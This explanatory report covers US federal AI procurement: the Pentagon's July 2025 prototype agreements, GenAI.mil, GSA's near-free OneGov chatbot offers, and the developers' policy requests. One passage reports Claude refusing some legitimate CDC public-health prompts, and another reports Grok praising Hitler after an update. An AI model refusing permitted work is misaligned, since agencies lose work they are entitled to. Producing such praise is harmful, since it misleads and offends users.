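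The guarantee Friar had talked about came from a supplier, Nvidia, which is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia's chips will be the only ones on the site. The company has reportedly also agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell at a loss (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

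### What the president and the companies gained

The announcement gave Trump a $500 billion figure to cite on his first full day in office, and he gave up almost nothing for it. He told reporters that he had already secured nearly $3 trillion of new investment, and that the money would normally have gone to China or other countries. The second claim cannot be true of the Abilene site, where construction had begun seven months earlier. If the companies later spent less than $500 billion, they would have to explain it to their investors, while Trump could still point to the announcement. Fortune (2025) listed Son, Ellison and Altman as the executives beside him, and each of them publicly credited him with making the project possible.

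Altman's gains were more specific. At the start of the winter, he was getting too little computing power from Microsoft, The Information reported, and he was vulnerable to Musk's influence with Trump. Stargate promised to help with both. Altman had neither donated to nor endorsed a presidential candidate in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal story in To Vima, but he had begun courting Trump's circle before the election, according to a New York Times story in Business Standard. After the ceremony, Musk could not easily turn the administration against OpenAI's plans without also attacking a project the president had called his own. Musk tried on the first night, but Trump did not withdraw his support.

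It is less clear whether the president's endorsement brought in money. It may have reassured some lenders, but the joint venture was still short of funds six months later. Bloomberg reported that August that American trade policy was partly to blame for the delay, so the endorsement had not protected the project from the president's own tariffs.

Ellison had other business with Trump that afternoon. In front of reporters, Trump suggested that Ellison buy TikTok and give half of it to the United States in exchange for the permit the app needed to operate. Ellison said it sounded like a good deal. The government did not get half, but in January 2026 Oracle and MGX, both Stargate investors, each took 15% of TikTok's American business in a sale Trump had approved. Nothing public connects the sale to Stargate, and Oracle had stored TikTok's American data for years. But Oracle was seeking a decision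 from Trump while Ellison was thanking him for Stargate.

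## What did the Pentagon buy from four AI developers in July 2025?

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supplies AI to the armed services, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the five frontier developers. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, meaning the government could spend up to that amount but did not have to. Meta, the fifth, received no award, though it had opened its Llama models to defence agencies the previous November.

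The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", according to CDAO (2025). An agentic workflow is a series of tasks that an AI system carries out largely by itself. A chatbot might summarise a request for spare parts, while an agent could also check the stock and place the order. Doug Matty, who ran the office, mentioned uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems, but the office did not say what each company would build.

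The Pentagon's CDAO endorsed generative AI, with safeguards, only in December 2024, after a study called Task Force Lima that lasted almost 18 months. That autumn the Marine Corps had told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

### One award to OpenAI, not two

OpenAI's award became public on 16 June, four weeks before the others, and the July announcement named the company again. The Pentagon's daily contract lists suggest that both refer to the same award. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists OpenAI's agreement, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists three more with consecutive numbers and identical sums.

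| Developer | Contractor on the list | Agreement number | Date listed | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (probably) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July | $1,999,998 |

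OpenAI is not on the July list, so the July announcement's count must include the company's June agreement. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* also describes three new contracts in addition to OpenAI's, and the four have a combined ceiling of $800 million.

xAI's name is on neither list. AIQ Phase LLC has a San Francisco address, the same terms as the others and the next number in the sequence, so it is very probably the entity through which xAI signed. The list does not explain the name, and anyone who searched it for xAI would have missed the award.

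The official lists don't support the claim in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are individual jobs under a shared contract. Each company has its own agreement. The Pentagon normally notes when firms must compete for each order, as it did that day for two companies that do refinishing work for the Army, but the AI entries have no such note.

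### How a prototype agreement works

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible but legally binding, and exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of purchasing rules, governs how an agency advertises the work, compares bids and checks costs in an ordinary purchase. Under a prototype agreement, the agency and the company negotiate most of the terms themselves, including who owns the resulting software and data.

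Congress meant these agreements to attract companies that rarely work for the military and would not set up special accounting systems for it. *HQ08832590012*, the record of the OpenAI agreement in the commercial database HigherGov, lists it as exempt from federal cost accounting standards. All four agreements are for a "fixed amount", so the government pays an agreed sum instead of reimbursing the company's costs.

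If an agency chose a company through competition and the prototype succeeds, the law lets the agency buy the finished product from that company without a new competition. That purchase can be worth more than the prototype agreement itself. In an example from outside AI on the June list, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton received, without competition, a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian sailors because the work followed a prototype agreement.

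HigherGov lists all four AI agreements as competitively awarded. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company's agreement was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). A developer could therefore want an agreement even if it expected to earn very little from the prototype.

The lighter rules worried Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had criticised OpenAI's 2024 change to its policy on military use. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she noted that experimental projects might not require testing or risk assessment. She argued that such checks were essential because CDAO itself said the work would address critical national security challenges. Her objection is much stronger for a tool that helps plan operations than for one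 that sorts personnel files. The announcements did not say which prototypes the companies would build, so outsiders could not tell how much her objection mattered.

### What the government actually committed

At signing, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to each company, or 1% of the ceiling, for a total of about $8 million. On the day of the July awards, the Army committed $9.97 million to building renovations at a base in New Jersey.

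The OpenAI agreement has the best public record of what followed its award. HigherGov's entry, last modified on 31 March 2026, more than nine months later, still shows a total commitment of $2.0 million. By then an amendment had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The entry includes the $200 million figure only because it reproduces the Pentagon's original announcement.

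HigherGov's entries for the other three agreements, *HQ08832590013* (Google), *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic) and *HQ08832590015* (AIQ Phase), also show $2.0 million each. They date from August 2025, so they don't show whether the Pentagon added money later.

Breaking Defense had contrasted OpenAI's award with the Pentagon's big technology contracts, which have huge headline values spread over many years but guarantee little of the money. By the following spring, OpenAI's award looked much like those contracts. Federal AI contracts commonly have ceilings far above the amounts committed, although the gap here is unusually wide. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found that agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts in its 2024 count, about 15% of their $4.6 billion potential value.

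Other military offices could also pay the developers. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year prototype agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and committed $3.5 million to it, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than CDAO had committed to the company under the better-known award. Public databases omit some classified spending, so the total could be larger than the published figures.

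Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million ceiling, the award would have been small for OpenAI. Spread over two years, it would have been $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of the more than $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reached in 2025. The $2.0 million commitment was about 0.01% of that revenue. Anthropic described a two-year agreement, and later procurement records also run to mid-2027, but the contract lists gave July 2026 as the expected completion date. Spending the full ceiling in one year would double the share to 1%. For the Pentagon, the combined ceiling of $800 million was less than 0.1% of an annual budget of roughly $1 trillion.

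The sums were too small to give OpenAI a financial reason to change its conduct to please the Pentagon. Expecting a large production contract might put more pressure on a company, but public records through March 2026 show no such contract resulting from OpenAI's prototype agreement.

### The products built for government

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on the day its award became public. The program combined ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot for government agencies announced in January, with the company's existing work for NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and the Air Force Research Laboratory. OpenAI also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and advance information about its future products (OpenAI, 2025).

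OpenAI and the Pentagon described the CDAO work differently. OpenAI emphasised cyber defence and administrative uses, such as improving health care for service members and making data on military purchases easier to examine. The official contract entry covered "warfighting" as well as office functions. A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the department needed talent from companies like OpenAI to build agents that would increase the "lethality" of the armed forces.

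An OpenAI spokesperson said that every use had to follow the company's policies, which prohibited using its tools to develop or use weapons. The previous year, CDAO had listed weapons development and testing among warfighting uses for AI. The Pentagon might therefore want to use OpenAI's tools under the agreement in ways the company's policies forbade. A conflict of this kind led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026.

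Anthropic's equivalent was Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The company announced it in June 2025, but the Pentagon had been using it through partners' platforms since March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June the government also approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data.

Anthropic has much less oversight of Claude Gov than of the commercial version, where its safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare therefore depended on the Pentagon complying with them, or on someone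 inside the government reporting a breach.

The commercial version could also frustrate agencies with unusual but legitimate needs. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary model for public health work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or negligent.

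By early 2026, defence and national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Much of this work ran through Palantir's classified systems. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's technology under the July award to analyse imagery and other intelligence, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two people familiar with the technology told the newspaper that American forces were using it during the war against Iran. The military therefore used what the July award produced, even though public records show little money for it.

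Google's offer relied more on its own infrastructure. It included Google's own AI chips, a platform for building agents and data centres in the continental United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Google also had systems with no internet connection that could already hold secret and top secret data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Kelly (2025), an executive in Google's public-sector business, wrote of the company's "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon" seven years after it withdrew from Project Maven.

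xAI announced Grok for Government on the same day as its award. It said that any federal agency could now buy its products, because they were on an official supplier list, and promised custom models for national security and science that would run on classified networks. Anthropic already had models in classified use when it won its award, whereas xAI was describing what it hoped to do.

### GenAI.mil

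The prototype agreements would reach only the offices that took part. When CDAO announced the July awards, it was already giving staff broader access to commercial models through an Army service built on software from the company Ask Sage. It had also put models inside older data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, the successor to the project Google had left.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff could use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* reports that by 2 February 2026 five of the six military branches had chosen it as their main AI platform, while the Coast Guard was testing another product. The platform had reportedly passed 1.1 million unique users, but that count includes anyone who logged in once, so it is a poor measure of how many people relied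 on the platform for their work.

The Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department* reported that xAI also agreed to supply government-adapted models to the department's staff. In autumn 2025, Anthropic began talks about joining, but they stalled because the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions.

GenAI.mil was a bigger commercial opportunity than the prototype agreements because a company on the platform could reach staff across the armed forces. OpenAI's CDAO agreement had received no significant new money by the end of March 2026, so if the Pentagon was paying for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil by then, it was probably doing so through another agreement.

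### The objections to xAI's award

After an update on 7 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers on X, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract amid Grok controversy* reported that xAI apologised publicly and said it had dealt with the problem. CDAO announced the award one week after the update.

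The Pentagon had probably chosen xAI before the episode, because negotiations take longer than a week, but it could have delayed the announcement to examine what had gone wrong. Grok's behaviour mattered for military use because a change to the model had quickly altered what it told users, and xAI had not caught the problem before release. An office that builds workflows on a commercial model needs to know when the supplier changes it and who has tested the new version.

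Another objection was that Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency until the end of May, about six weeks before the award. Federal law forbids both part-time and permanent officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests. Nothing public shows that Musk influenced CDAO's choice. But his team had worked inside many agencies, so rivals could reasonably ask whether he had learned anything useful about federal plans or had made officials reluctant to turn his company down.

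Musk's relations with Trump make it less likely that xAI's award was a simple favour. In June the two men quarrelled publicly over Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of all Musk's companies, according to Fortune (2025). Musk later apologised for some of his messages, according to an AFP story on SpaceWar. His companies had received more than $38 billion in federal contracts over the years, so even the full $200 million ceiling was small beside their existing business. xAI also won the same sum as Anthropic, whose chief executive had supported Trump's opponent, which would be odd if CDAO was rewarding loyalty.

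In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to question the award, citing Grok's record and the possibility that Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government. Hegseth does not appear to have answered publicly. The equal sums show that CDAO did not favour xAI over its rivals once it had chosen the four companies, but not why it chose xAI. The Pentagon could have explained that choice by publishing how it compared the candidates.

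### Executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025, three days before OpenAI's award became public, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit. The Army called it Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps, and wanted its members to advise on technology for about 120 hours a year. The four were

- Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer;
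- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer;
- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer;
- Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

OpenAI's award must have been in preparation well before Weil joined the unit, although the timing looks suspicious. Membership was also a poor predictor of who won, since Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with nobody in the unit, while Meta had an executive in it and received none.

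The greater concern is what the executives could learn or influence later. Conflict-of-interest law treats reservists on training duty as part-time government employees and bars them from working on specific matters, such as a contract, in which they have a financial stake. It is much less restrictive about general advice. An OpenAI executive who urged the Army to use more AI agents would be giving general advice, even though his employer would be one of the few companies able to benefit. He would also learn how officers thought about their needs, while competitors with no one in the unit would have to find this out through ordinary sales meetings.

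Four part-time advisers could do little by themselves to help anyone hold power unlawfully, and the Army announced their names, whereas collusion suggests secrecy. Detachment 201 is better evidence of how much the industry and the military had come to share staff. OpenAI had also recruited former national security officials. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sat on its board, and Katrina Mulligan, who led its national security partnerships, had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army.

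### What the awards gave besides money

The awards probably did less for classified access than their national security language suggests. Anthropic and Google already had systems approved for classified work. OpenAI had focused on unclassified uses and did not agree to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network until 27 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's prototype work may have helped it gain officials' trust, but the immediate reason for the agreement was the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that day.

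The companies' gain in credibility is clearer. Large corporate customers often treat sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. Mulligan told DefenseScoop that the ceiling reflected the Pentagon's "trust in OpenAI". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described the $200 million as a ceiling in their announcements, but many headlines reported it as a $200 million contract, so each company got credit for a much larger deal than the government had paid for. xAI needed the added credibility most because its chatbot had just caused the company embarrassment.

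The agreements also brought engineers and officials into regular contact. Anthropic said that it would build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data and exchange technical insights, performance data and operational feedback. A developer would learn which military tasks its models did badly, which is hard to learn from outside, and the Pentagon would learn what the models could do and could influence later versions. Such contact is normal between customers and suppliers of complex technology. It would make a secret arrangement easier to organise, but most of the people involved would be programme staff and engineers who had no say over how political leaders used the tools.

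CDAO had its own reasons to want the agreements. Several of its senior posts were empty after the change of administration, and there were rumours that the Pentagon might cut the office or merge it with others. Breaking Defense thought managing a major contract would help the office survive.

The wider department gained a choice of suppliers. Four competing companies were harder to involve in a secret plan than one, because a company that refused could expose the others. But a refusal would also hurt the government less if it could turn to a competitor. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and three of those vendors had won the same award as Anthropic in 2025.

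## Why did AI developers sell to federal agencies for a dollar or less?

Three weeks after the Pentagon awards of July 2025, which covered military work, the same developers began selling their chatbots to the rest of the government for almost nothing. On 6 August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 a year. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and xAI had made similar offers, and Meta had added Llama, which was already free, to the same programme.

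### How OneGov works

GSA launched the OneGov programme in April 2025, a month after Trump ordered agencies to consolidate their purchasing. Agencies had long negotiated separate contracts for the same software and often paid different prices. Under OneGov, GSA bargains with the software maker for all of them and gets one price that any agency can use. Its leverage comes from the federal government's size as a customer. GSA's *OneGov IT* puts federal IT spending at more than $100 billion a year and claims discounts of 70% to 90%.

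GSA keeps a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices, the Multiple Award Schedule, and each agency places its own orders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products were in the catalogue through Carahsoft, a Virginia reseller that lists products from more than 300 companies. To create the $1 offers, GSA only had to change Carahsoft's price list. No agency had to order anything, and GSA committed no money.

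In practice, the low price freed agencies from most of the usual duty to get quotes. GSA says that agencies must still follow the normal ordering rules, but those rules let an agency place an order below the "micro-purchase" threshold, then $10,000, with any supplier in the catalogue without comparing quotes. An agency could therefore give its whole staff a chatbot for $1 without considering whether a different one would suit it better.

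### The 2025 offers

| Product | Price | Announced | Term | Buyers | What the offer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 6 August | One year | Federal agencies | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models; training |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 12 August | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government; technical support |
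| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 21 August | One year | Federal agencies | Gemini models, the NotebookLM research tool and tools for building agents |
| Llama | Free | 22 September | None, since anyone can download it | Federal agencies | Model weights to run on the agency's own systems |
| Grok | $0.42 per organisation | 25 September | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast; xAI engineers; training |

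An agency that took all four paid offers would have spent $2.89. Meta's Llama was already free, so GSA's role was to check that it met federal requirements. An agency using Llama still had to pay for the computers to run it.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's $1 price covered an agency or a single user. In August 2026 GSA's online list gave the price as "$1 per User", and news reports such as *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) repeated it. But the original GSA release promised access for "$1 Per Agency", and the reseller's terms, in Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, specify a "price per organization". *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (Poulson) reports that the Federal Communications Commission paid $1 in total for an 85-day pilot in July 2026. That pilot could have had a single user, but the reseller's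 terms are clear enough to conclude that the fee was flat. Either way, the price was nominal, since even at $1 per user a department with 80,000 staff would have paid $80,000 a year.

Carahsoft also limited buyers to Anthropic's smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, excluding the more capable Opus. GSA had promised "frontier models" in its release without mentioning this limit.

### What the developers stood to gain

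Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* presents the price as a way to remove cost barriers, so that federal workers could use the same AI as private companies. The offers also made commercial sense. Agencies were not yet buying much AI, as Brookings' count of federal contracts had shown, so the developers gave up little revenue.

Selling at these prices could win developers market share before agencies had settled on a supplier. An agency that adopts a chatbot writes rules for it, trains staff to use it and connects it to internal documents, and employees get used to how it responds. All of this makes it easier to renew than to switch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* described OpenAI's offer as a push for adoption and cited a Bloomberg report that it was the steepest technology discount GSA had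 ever negotiated.

The offers also left the companies with more to sell. xAI's agreement let agencies upgrade to paid subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. Google combined its 47-cent chatbot with a 20% discount on its cloud services, a much larger business, and Anthropic could still charge for its best model.

Developers may also have benefited, to a limited extent, from data on how agencies used their products. Under Carahsoft's terms, Anthropic will not train its models on what customers type into Claude for Enterprise. A developer can still learn how many people use a product and, by helping agencies install it, which tasks they want done. xAI promised dedicated engineers, and its co-founder Ross Nordeen said in the GSA release that the company wanted to "deeply understand the needs of our government". Competitors without engineers in the agencies would find it harder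 to learn those needs.

Finally, the offers earned goodwill. They began two weeks after Trump published his AI Action Plan and ordered agencies not to buy "woke AI". They gave GSA quick evidence that the plan was working. In GSA's releases, Altman said OpenAI was "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan" and Musk thanked the president by name. Amodei spoke of American leadership in AI and did not mention Trump. Anthropic's offer did not prevent the president from ordering agencies to stop using its products six months later.

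### Below-cost prices and the law

Running a chatbot for thousands of employees costs more than a dollar. Under federal purchasing rules, a supplier is "buying-in" when it bids below its expected costs and hopes to recover the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. Garland (2026), a procurement lawyer whose clients include technology companies and the government, applies the term to the OneGov offers in *The coming AI reckoning*.

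The rules in force in August 2025 did not forbid buying-in, but they required contracting officers to stop the supplier from recovering its losses through contract changes or later contracts for which the government analyses the supplier's costs. Agencies normally buy commercial software at market prices without analysing those costs, so the rules gave them little protection against a steep renewal price.

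A service worth far more than its price also resembles a gift. Agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, and the Antideficiency Act bars them from accepting volunteered services. Charging even a nominal price makes the transaction a purchase, which avoids most of this problem. Unlike the inaugural donations, these discounts benefited agencies and taxpayers, and GSA published the terms. Like any good discount, they could still make officials grateful to the supplier.

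Ask Sage, a small company that sells access to several developers' models, tried to have the offers cancelled. It claimed that they broke rules on security, competition and the pricing of commercial products, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, called the offers "100% designed to get people locked in". He also had a commercial reason to object, since few agencies would pay for his product if they could get ChatGPT or Claude for a dollar.

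The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, hears complaints about federal contracts. In December 2025 it dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers without deciding whether the prices were lawful. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its decision on Claude, gives two reasons:

- GSA had made the offer by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO does not normally review contract modifications.
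- GAO would review a modification that went beyond the original contract's scope, but only if an actual or potential bidder for that contract complained. Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers.

Any company that sells only through a reseller would face the same obstacle, so the companies the offers hurt most may have no way to challenge them at GAO.

### The lock-in argument

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much, even if a rival is better or cheaper. Garland cites the Department of Veterans Affairs, which signed a Microsoft contract in April 2025 worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. He warns that a $1 deal could grow into something similar after decades of renewals.

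Garland argues that agencies can easily move ordinary text from one AI product to another, but not a model they have fine-tuned (trained further on their own material) or an agent they have built with one company's tools. The more an agency customises a product, the more it loses by leaving, an effect he calls "cognitive incumbency".

Chaillan's complaint concerned a simpler feature, the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. An agency with API access to several models can switch between them without changing what its staff see. According to Garland, the cheap offers generally covered only the developers' own chat products, not the API.

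The Microsoft comparison overstates the danger for basic chatbots. The department's contract covers software that its staff have used for decades, whereas someone who drafts emails with Claude can switch to Gemini the next day. Garland's point is much stronger for custom agents, which agencies were only beginning to build in 2025. GSA argues that because agencies remain free to choose their products, OneGov does not create lock-in, but that freedom matters less once an agency has built its work around one product.

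### What happened when the offers expired

In August 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Two of the four paid offers changed that autumn.

OpenAI moved first, with a new agreement that GSA announced on 10 September. The agreement replaced the flat fee with a 50% discount on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028 and sets no minimum order. OpenAI also waived its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*).

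Anthropic extended its dollar offer to 31 October. On 27 October, GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude tokens, again with no minimum order, and state and local governments could buy too. The new agreement covers the API, according to MeriTalk, which partly answers Chaillan's complaint. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in late November, shows the discount lasting until January 2029. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.)

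Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer twice, first to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. xAI's original offer was still running. By the end of November, agencies had to pay for ChatGPT and Claude based on usage but could still get Gemini and Grok for less than a dollar combined.

### One agency's bill

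Suppose an agency has 5,000 regular chatbot users and the standard price averages $5 per million tokens. Each user uses a million tokens a month, or about 20 requests of 2,500 tokens every working day. Prices vary widely by model, and tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads.

These users would consume 60 billion tokens a year, which would cost $300,000 at the standard price. If 250 of them also used agents to work through long documents or write software, and each consumed another 100 million tokens a month, that would add 300 billion tokens a year, or $1.5 million.

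| Annual use | 2025 flat fee | Tokens at 50% off | Tokens at 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | $1 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| Chat, plus agents for 250 people | $1 | $900,000 | $1,080,000 |

At 50% off, chat alone costs $30 per user per year, compared with the $180 licence fee that OpenAI waived. But once agents are involved, 5% of users account for more than five-sixths of the cost. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Forrester, a research firm, has made the same point about power users in private companies. Under the flat fee, neither the agency nor its staff had any reason to notice this, because extra use cost them nothing.

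The timing made it harder for agencies to budget for OpenAI's token prices, which took effect on the first day of the 2027 fiscal year. Agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House about a year earlier. In September 2025 they had only just received the dollar offers and could not have known how much their staff would use the products. A percentage discount also doesn't cap their costs, because the company can still raise the standard price.

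GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow for eight to ten months as the introductory prices end. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that he thinks agencies are starting to ration tokens, as some private companies already do. If he is right, the cheap offers created less dependence than critics feared.

### The savings and usage figures

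GSA said in September 2026 that its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and covered about 3.5 million federal employees. By late October it put the savings at about $1.6 billion. The September figures imply a saving of about $400 per employee, which is real only if agencies would otherwise have paid that much more for each one. Many would probably have bought fewer licences or none.

The employee count is also a doubtful measure of use. Garland notes that an earlier GSA figure of 3.4 million was slightly larger than the estimated federal workforce. GSA may have included military personnel, or counted people more than once if their agency ordered several products. NDTV Profit reported that all 3.5 million had used ChatGPT, but OpenAI claimed only that more than 1 million government employees had access to it.

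Anthropic estimated that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. It also said weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February 2026, and use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. The company did not give the starting number for either figure. The president's order to stop using its products came at the end of February.

### Do several suppliers weaken the capture worry?

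Capture means that a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with instead of the public. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) warned that the dollar deals could make the government reliant on a few technology companies and increase their power over it. Having four suppliers at similar prices should make it harder for any one of them to gain that power.

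The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the best test so far of whether an agency can manage without a model it has adopted. It gave Claude to its staff in December 2025 and disabled it after the president's order. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. The department kept working in the meantime, so it could evidently manage without Claude.

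Yet in October 2026, with the dollar offer about to expire, HHS announced that it would buy Claude for six months without competition, arguing that no other product would do. It listed ordinary needs such as chat, drafting and summarising. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be admitting in the notice that it depended on Claude (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). She later asked in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* why the department had not prepared for an end date that was public. HHS seems to have stayed with Claude because switching was inconvenient, despite other suppliers' low prices. It plans to hold a competition for a longer contract with several suppliers, which would be a fairer test of whether rivals can win the work.

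Competition among the four also does little to limit their influence as a group, because all of them benefit if agencies spend more on AI, whichever company wins a particular order. Near-zero prices favour companies that can afford to lose money for a year over smaller ones such as Ask Sage, whose product would have made it easier to switch between the large developers' models. GSA's own platform, USAi, lets agencies try several companies' models in one place. It was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of use.

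## What did the companies ask the administration for, and what did they get?

The developers told the White House what they wanted from it five months before they began selling chatbots to agencies for a dollar. In February 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, invited suggestions for the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported more than 8,700 submissions soon after the deadline, and Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) later reported over 10,000.

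### The requests of March 2025

OpenAI's first request was for relief from state law. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year and proposed a voluntary arrangement in which companies would share what they learned about their models with the federal government in return for liability protections and exemption from state rules on frontier model safety. Lawyers call this preemption, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant the exemption.

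Google also wanted federal preemption for frontier models, according to its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Google argued developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. The column's author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.

In its submission, OpenAI cited California's SB 1047 as the kind of law it wanted to avoid. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, and Musk had supported it. After it was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's new request with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation.

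Anthropic (2025) asked the government to build its own capacity to test powerful models for national security risks, and to keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. It also asked for tighter export controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. Its most ambitious request was for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, when it expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts. It did not ask for relief from state laws.

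All the developers that sell closed models wanted easier federal sales. OpenAI complained that the security review for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in private business. It recommended wider use of other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts the Pentagon used for its awards that summer. Google wanted agencies to buy from several suppliers and asked for action against restrictive software licensing, a complaint probably aimed at Microsoft. Meta asked agencies to favour open models such as Llama and opposed export controls on them.

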